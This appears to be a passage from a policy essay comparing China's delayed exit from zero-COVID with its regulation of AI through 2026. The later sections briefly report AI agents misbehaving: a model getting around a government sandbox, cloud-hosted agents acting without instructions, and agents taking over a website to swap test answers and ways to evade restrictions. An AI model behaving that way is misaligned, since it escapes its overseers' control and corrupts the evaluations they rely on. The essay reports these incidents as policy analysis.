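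Officials also learn from promotions which mistakes the leadership will forgive. Li Qiang was Shanghai's party secretary, its most senior official, during the lockdown of 2022, and in March 2023 he became premier, the head of China's government. Dan Wang, whose book *Breakneck* (2025) describes China as a state run by engineers, said on the ChinaTalk podcast that Li, the "most hated emblem" of zero-COVID, had risen as high as anyone can under Xi. Wang thinks this must have angered officials who had managed their own cities better. Schneider, the podcast's host, concluded that loyalty counts for more than performance at the top of the party.

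Wang acknowledges that Li may have resisted a harsh lockdown before carrying out his orders. Li was also a protégé of Xi, so he may have been promoted despite the Shanghai lockdown, not because of it. Still, Hubei's leaders lost their posts in 2020 after failing to contain the virus, while Li was promoted after a lockdown in which people went hungry. An official who compared the two cases would see little reason to warn Beijing that a policy was doing more harm than good.

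### Seven months of warning

The government had a public estimate of the harm an unprepared exit would do. In *Modeling transmission of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron in China*, published in May 2022, Cai, Deng and colleagues simulated a nationwide Omicron wave, using early data from Shanghai's outbreak and vaccination rates by age. They projected about 1.55 million deaths, with demand for intensive care peaking at 15.6 times capacity. They also found that vaccines and antiviral drugs for vulnerable people, together with some continued restrictions, could keep hospitals from being overwhelmed. In a report published the same month by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Mark and Schuman (2022) already called zero-COVID "faltering". Australia and New Zealand had given up their own versions in 2021.

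Old people in China had weak protection, partly because vaccination rates were low, as in Shanghai, and partly because the vaccines available to them were less effective than foreign mRNA vaccines. Fung, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID policy* that two doses of CoronaVac, a widely used Chinese vaccine, cut deaths among people over 80 by about 55 percent before Omicron, and that vaccines of this type worked less well against Omicron. The government authorised foreign mRNA vaccines for expatriates but never for its own citizens. In a commentary after the November protests, Pei urged Xi to import them at once, warning that hospitals would otherwise be overwhelmed.

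The Twenty Measures did order some preparations, but only 26 days before the exit. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that infections then doubled every 1.6 days, about three times as fast as in early November. From their model, they estimate that 97 percent of the population caught the virus in December. The chief epidemiologist of China's disease-control centre put the figure at about 80 percent by mid-January. On either estimate, around a billion people were infected within weeks.

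### How many people died

The health commission reported 59,938 COVID-related deaths between 8 December and 12 January, counting only those in hospitals. By 30 January the official total was about 81,000. The true toll was almost certainly much higher, but the government has not published full death records, so researchers have had to estimate it indirectly.

The best-known estimate comes from Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy*. They counted obituaries of current and retired staff at two universities in Beijing and one in Harbin. At the Beijing universities, deaths in December 2022 were about five times the expected number. They then used internet searches for words such as "crematorium" to extend the result to the other provinces, and estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in two months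 (95 percent confidence interval 0.71 to 4.43 million). The calculation depends on 203 deaths at the three universities, whose staff were older than the general population but also better off.

Fung and colleagues reviewed this study and six others. The four national estimates among them range from 0.71 to 1.87 million deaths, and Xiao and colleagues' is the highest. The reviewers rated all four at high risk of bias. Jha and colleagues asked a national sample about deaths in their families and estimated 1.35 million. Only two studies used official death records, and each covered just one part of Shanghai. In the larger area, a district, 20,990 people died in eleven weeks, when about 7,650 would have been normal. Other estimates are much lower, including a projection by Ioannidis and colleagues of 153,000 to 249,000 COVID deaths, based on death rates in Hong Kong and South Korea.

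Even the lowest of the four national estimates is almost nine times the official total of 81,000 deaths. The estimates range from about half the toll that Cai and colleagues had projected to more than that toll. The evidence is too uncertain to say whether the preparations of late 2022 saved anyone, but there is little sign that they changed the outcome much.

### Whether the delay saved lives

Defenders of zero-COVID reply that keeping the policy for three years saved lives, because most people were exposed to the virus only after they had been vaccinated and it had become milder. *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2023) estimates from online searches for mourning and funeral terms that China had about 1.48 million fewer deaths than expected from January 2020 to November 2022. Subtracting the roughly 713,000 excess deaths in the exit wave leaves a net 767,000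 fewer deaths than expected. The study states that its figures may be imprecise.

The net figure depends heavily on the size of the exit wave, and the study uses the lowest of the national estimates. With Jha and colleagues' estimate, the gain shrinks to about 130,000 lives, and with Xiao and colleagues' it becomes a loss of about 390,000. But the study compares China with its own normal years, and an uncontrolled epidemic in 2020, with no vaccine, would have killed far more people than die in a normal year. All of these figures therefore probably understate the benefit of the early controls.

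The reply is therefore a strong defence of zero-COVID in 2020 and 2021, but a much weaker one for 2022. Omicron had arrived by the spring, so the government was no longer gaining time for a milder variant to replace a deadlier one, though it could still have gained time for vaccination. Ending the controls in May would have been about as dangerous as ending them in December, and Cai and colleagues' projection was a good reason to wait, provided that the government used the time to protect old people. It had the capacity, having fully vaccinated a billion people by September 2021. Yet when it issued the Ten Measures in December, it was still calling for faster vaccination of people over 80.

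## Whether the pattern would hold for AI policy

Angela Zhang's 2024 article *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* names COVID-19 control as one of several crises in which the Chinese government acted forcefully but so late that the damage was hard to undo. It warns that lenient rules on AI could end in accidents and even disasters. But the article does not compare the two cases in detail, and AI differs from COVID in ways that could delay a correction or make it less effective.

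### How AI differs from COVID

In December 2022 the government was removing controls, which mostly meant telling people to stop doing things they disliked. If its policy on AI risk were failing, it would probably have to add controls, for example by making developers test their models for dangerous abilities or by stopping a release. That is harder because it would need agreed tests, inspectors who understand the models, and companies that comply.

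The sealing of Wuhan in January 2020 is therefore a closer match, and it gives some support to both readings. The government added drastic controls within days, but only after weeks of suppressed warnings. The technology crackdown also showed that Beijing can restrict companies almost overnight. It could probably add controls on AI quickly too, but it might act only after the harm was done.

COVID and the lockdowns were also much easier to see than the risks from AI. People outside the company that trained a model might not know that it could help someone build a weapon, so the public would have nothing to protest about. Zhang points out that China's rules on generative AI do not cover systems that companies use internally or sell only to other businesses, so much research and experimentation is unregulated. By January 2024, Chinese developers had introduced 238 large language models, and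 regulators had approved about 40 of them.

Unlike a lockdown, the release of an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, cannot be reversed once people have downloaded them. Chinese companies have promoted models with public weights, partly because security teams can inspect and adapt them. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that others can also modify and redistribute such models with little oversight. Even a fast decision comes too late for weights that have already spread, but it would help with a model that runs only on a company's own servers, because the company can still withdraw it.

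The state also has more to lose by tightening AI policy than it had by ending zero-COVID. It invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, and Zhang concludes that it has no strong commitment to regulating them strictly. American limits on chip exports weaken its incentive further, because strict rules could leave Chinese companies even further behind. Yu (2026), in *China’s Approach to AI*, describes how the state plans power stations and data centres together and steers state-linked buyers towards Chinese chips. Eric Xu, a chairman of the technology company Huawei, has even suggested that Chinese developers may need to speed up until they can "also feel the risks" that worry Americans, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

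These interests would probably delay tighter AI regulation without ruling it out. During the technology crackdown, the party wrecked a private tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars. The party also cares a great deal about order, which an AI system outside human control would threaten.

### The 2023 rules and the cycle of control

China's record on AI policy is more direct evidence than any analogy. By February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the authorities had told Tencent and Ant not to offer ChatGPT. On 11 April the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI. The draft would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data and their models' output, which was practically impossible.

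Chinese scholars held roundtables and proposed amendments, while Baidu and other companies lobbied in private. The final version, published in July, adopted many of the scholars' suggestions. It still required providers to register any service that could influence public opinion and to pass a security assessment before launching it.

The regulator had corrected a bad rule within about three months, before it took effect. That does not fit easily with Zhang's dynamic pyramid model, in which leaders learn of a problem only once the damage is severe. However, regulators publish drafts to collect objections, and these came from an industry that the government wanted to help. The episode is good evidence that officials listen when companies find a rule too strict, but someone who thought a rule too weak would have no such industry supporting them.

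Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2025, see the softer rules as part of a longer cycle. They argue that Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and the economy is growing, and loosens it when it feels behind. From 2017 to early 2020, it promoted AI with few rules. It then cracked down on technology companies, at a time when growth had recovered to 8.4 percent and many in the party thought China had caught up with the United States. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 ended that confidence, as the economy was slumping and new American export controls threatened China's supply of chips.

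Singer and Sheehan count the White Paper protests among the pressures that made economic recovery urgent at the time and led Beijing to relax its AI policy. If they are right, some of the pressures that ended the lockdowns also led to more lenient AI rules.

Neither of the two factors in this cycle measures how dangerous AI has become. The leadership would tighten control when it felt confident enough to do so, which might be long after the risk had grown. But Beijing gains confidence as Chinese models improve, so control may increase as the models become more powerful. Since early 2025 one factor has favoured tighter control and the other looser control. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, but the wider economy stayed weak. Singer and Sheehan did not predict which factor would prevail. Their theory rests on only three completed periods, and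 regulators issued important rules even in the most recent period of loosening.

Zhang is more willing to forecast. In *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, an interview published by The Strategist, she said that lax rules today could lead to a regulatory crisis later because of the same information lag she sees in other policies.

By December 2026 no such crisis had come, and the rules had tightened gradually. The requirement to label AI-generated content, for example, began as a barely enforced clause in a 2021 regulation, went through several more precise versions, and became a full set of requirements in autumn 2025 (Sheehan, *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*). Enforcement then became stricter, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). The regulator penalised apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI (Mills, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement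 in 2026*, 2026). Four years is slow, but policy did not swing from one extreme to the other. This counts against Zhang's forecast so far, though the party has always watched online content closely and may be less attentive to other dangers.

### Planning for an AI emergency

China has started planning for AI emergencies before any great harm has occurred. In February 2025 a new national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In April Xi told the Politburo that China should "establish systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". That September a standards committee issued guidelines that sort AI incidents into four levels of severity and cover every stage from prevention to recovery.

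Officials have also described the most extreme risks. A government-backed safety framework of September 2024 listed the risk that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added that AI's intelligence might leap suddenly. But Chinese policymakers still largely regard AI as governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). That confidence may make them slow to notice if they are losing control.

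In 2022, local officials who prepared for the end of zero-COVID risked looking disloyal, whereas an official who prepares for an AI accident is doing what Xi asked. In a July 2026 speech, Xi went further and called for constant improvement of "measures to forestall loss of control". The speech is quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

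However, the plans have so far required little of developers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026; first appeared November 2025), whose first author is at Tsinghua University, proposes to change this through frontier safety policies, in which a developer states in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. For instance, a developer might promise not to release a model that gives substantial help in making biological weapons until the developer has added specified safeguards.

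The government already has most of the powers this would take. Companies must register public-facing models and have them assessed before release, and a national standard of April 2025 lists 31 risks to check, mostly concerning content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. Zhang and colleagues suggest making registration conditional on a safety policy and on tests for catastrophic risks. A February 2024 draft had told developers to pay attention to models that might copy themselves, write malware or help make biological and chemical weapons, so the committee had considered these dangers before it settled on a narrower list. A state-led benchmark, begun in July 2026, likewise addresses data leaks and false answers (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

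Chinese companies were doing little of this voluntarily. Three of them, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, but Zhang and colleagues found that none had done so. In a survey they cite, only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication but did not release the findings. The situation resembles mid-2022, when the government could have vaccinated far more old people in advance but did not.

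### Agents and jobs in 2026

The government acted quickly on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. An open-source agent called OpenClaw spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. In February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that others could take control of the agent, and in March the national cybersecurity response centre warned that it might delete emails and important business data. Central regulators then restricted its use in state-owned companies and government offices, after it had become popular but before it had caused any known disaster. This was an easy case because anyone could see the agent spreading and the state was mainly restricting its own staff.

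In May the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents in general. Developers have to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour and recovering from it, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. These guidelines too came before any known serious accident in China.

The next warning came from abroad in August, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the limits of a British government institute's sandbox, an isolated testing environment. Thorbecke credits the finding to an American company, Frontier Security. In October, agents hosted on Tencent's cloud service acted without instructions. Rahmoune (2026) reported this as a first for China in *IA : en Chine aussi, on commence à détecter des agents IA*.

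On 14 September, between these two incidents, the government issued a third version of its safety framework, in which officials warned of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI that might exceed human control. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) discussed the framework two days later. Officials had also published the previous two versions in September, so Kimi K3 was probably not the reason for the third.

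American accidents may have had more influence. On 17 September the Ministry of State Security published an account of OpenAI agents that had taken over a German programmers' website in May and June. The agents posted more than 10,000 messages there, swapping test answers and ways to evade restrictions, according to Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026). Beijing can therefore learn from foreign accidents before China has a serious one. But Chinese officials risk nothing by publicising an American company's failure, so the account is weak evidence that they would be as open about a Chinese one.

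Policy on jobs followed public anger. In June 2024, soon after Baidu began expanding its driverless taxis in Wuhan, a taxi company there published a letter accusing technology companies of taking drivers' livelihoods. Two weeks later one of the driverless taxis hit a pedestrian, and the argument over them spread across social media. Sheehan also heard that drivers had paralysed the service by booking rides and cancelling them, but he could find no record of it. Several influential people in Chinese AI policy told him independently that the outcry had changed official thinking. In early 2024 he asked about a dozen such people to rank seven AI risks, and they put jobs sixth; a similar group put jobs second in early 2026. He calls these surveys very unscientific, but official documents changed in the same direction.

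In the second half of 2025 the government called for assessments of how AI projects would affect employment, and a standards group explained how to carry them out. The assessments were still voluntary in early 2026. *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* (Zhang and Fan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan that calls for the assessments in high-impact projects and urges employers to give affected workers advance notice. The plan came more than two years after the outcry in Wuhan, but before any mass unemployment. Public anger changed policy, as it did in the White Paper protests, but this time the change was gradual. Job loss is also an unusually visible risk, so this case is weak evidence about how China would respond to dangers that only a few engineers would notice.

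The government was planning broader rules by then. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of reports by Bloomberg and others, describes safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Officials would review the standards regularly and update outdated ones. Regular review would make it easier to correct a mistake before a crisis, but the officials gave no text or timetable.

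### Talks with the United States, and delay elsewhere

China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes matching statements from both governments. On 19 November, Xi and Donald Trump agreed in Shenzhen on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), although Washington had tightened its chip restrictions just beforehand.

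The talks came after the American incidents of that summer but before any catastrophe. Thorbecke objects that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, and notes that Beijing declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line in 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. The channel also depends on each government knowing about its own country's accidents, and Beijing could not report one that a Chinese company or local official had hidden from it.

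Delay is not unique to China. When Xi and Trump met in September, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, though some states have acted. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York will require reports of safety incidents within 72 hours.

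The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But in July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Mills.

Western companies have also put off or abandoned safety measures. Eight of the twenty companies that made the Seoul commitments failed to publish a framework, and most of the eight were not Chinese. In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, because it doubted that pausing alone would do much good. The public learned of the OpenAI agents on the German website only months later.

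China may differ more in how a worried employee's warning gets out of a company. Thorbecke mentions an Anthropic researcher who resigned and said publicly that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone within a decade. Chinese developers do publish some warnings. A recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, calls the behaviour of agents "untrustworthy". But a general warning about agents is much safer to publish than a report of one's own accident, especially in a country where police reprimanded a doctor for telling his classmates about a new disease.
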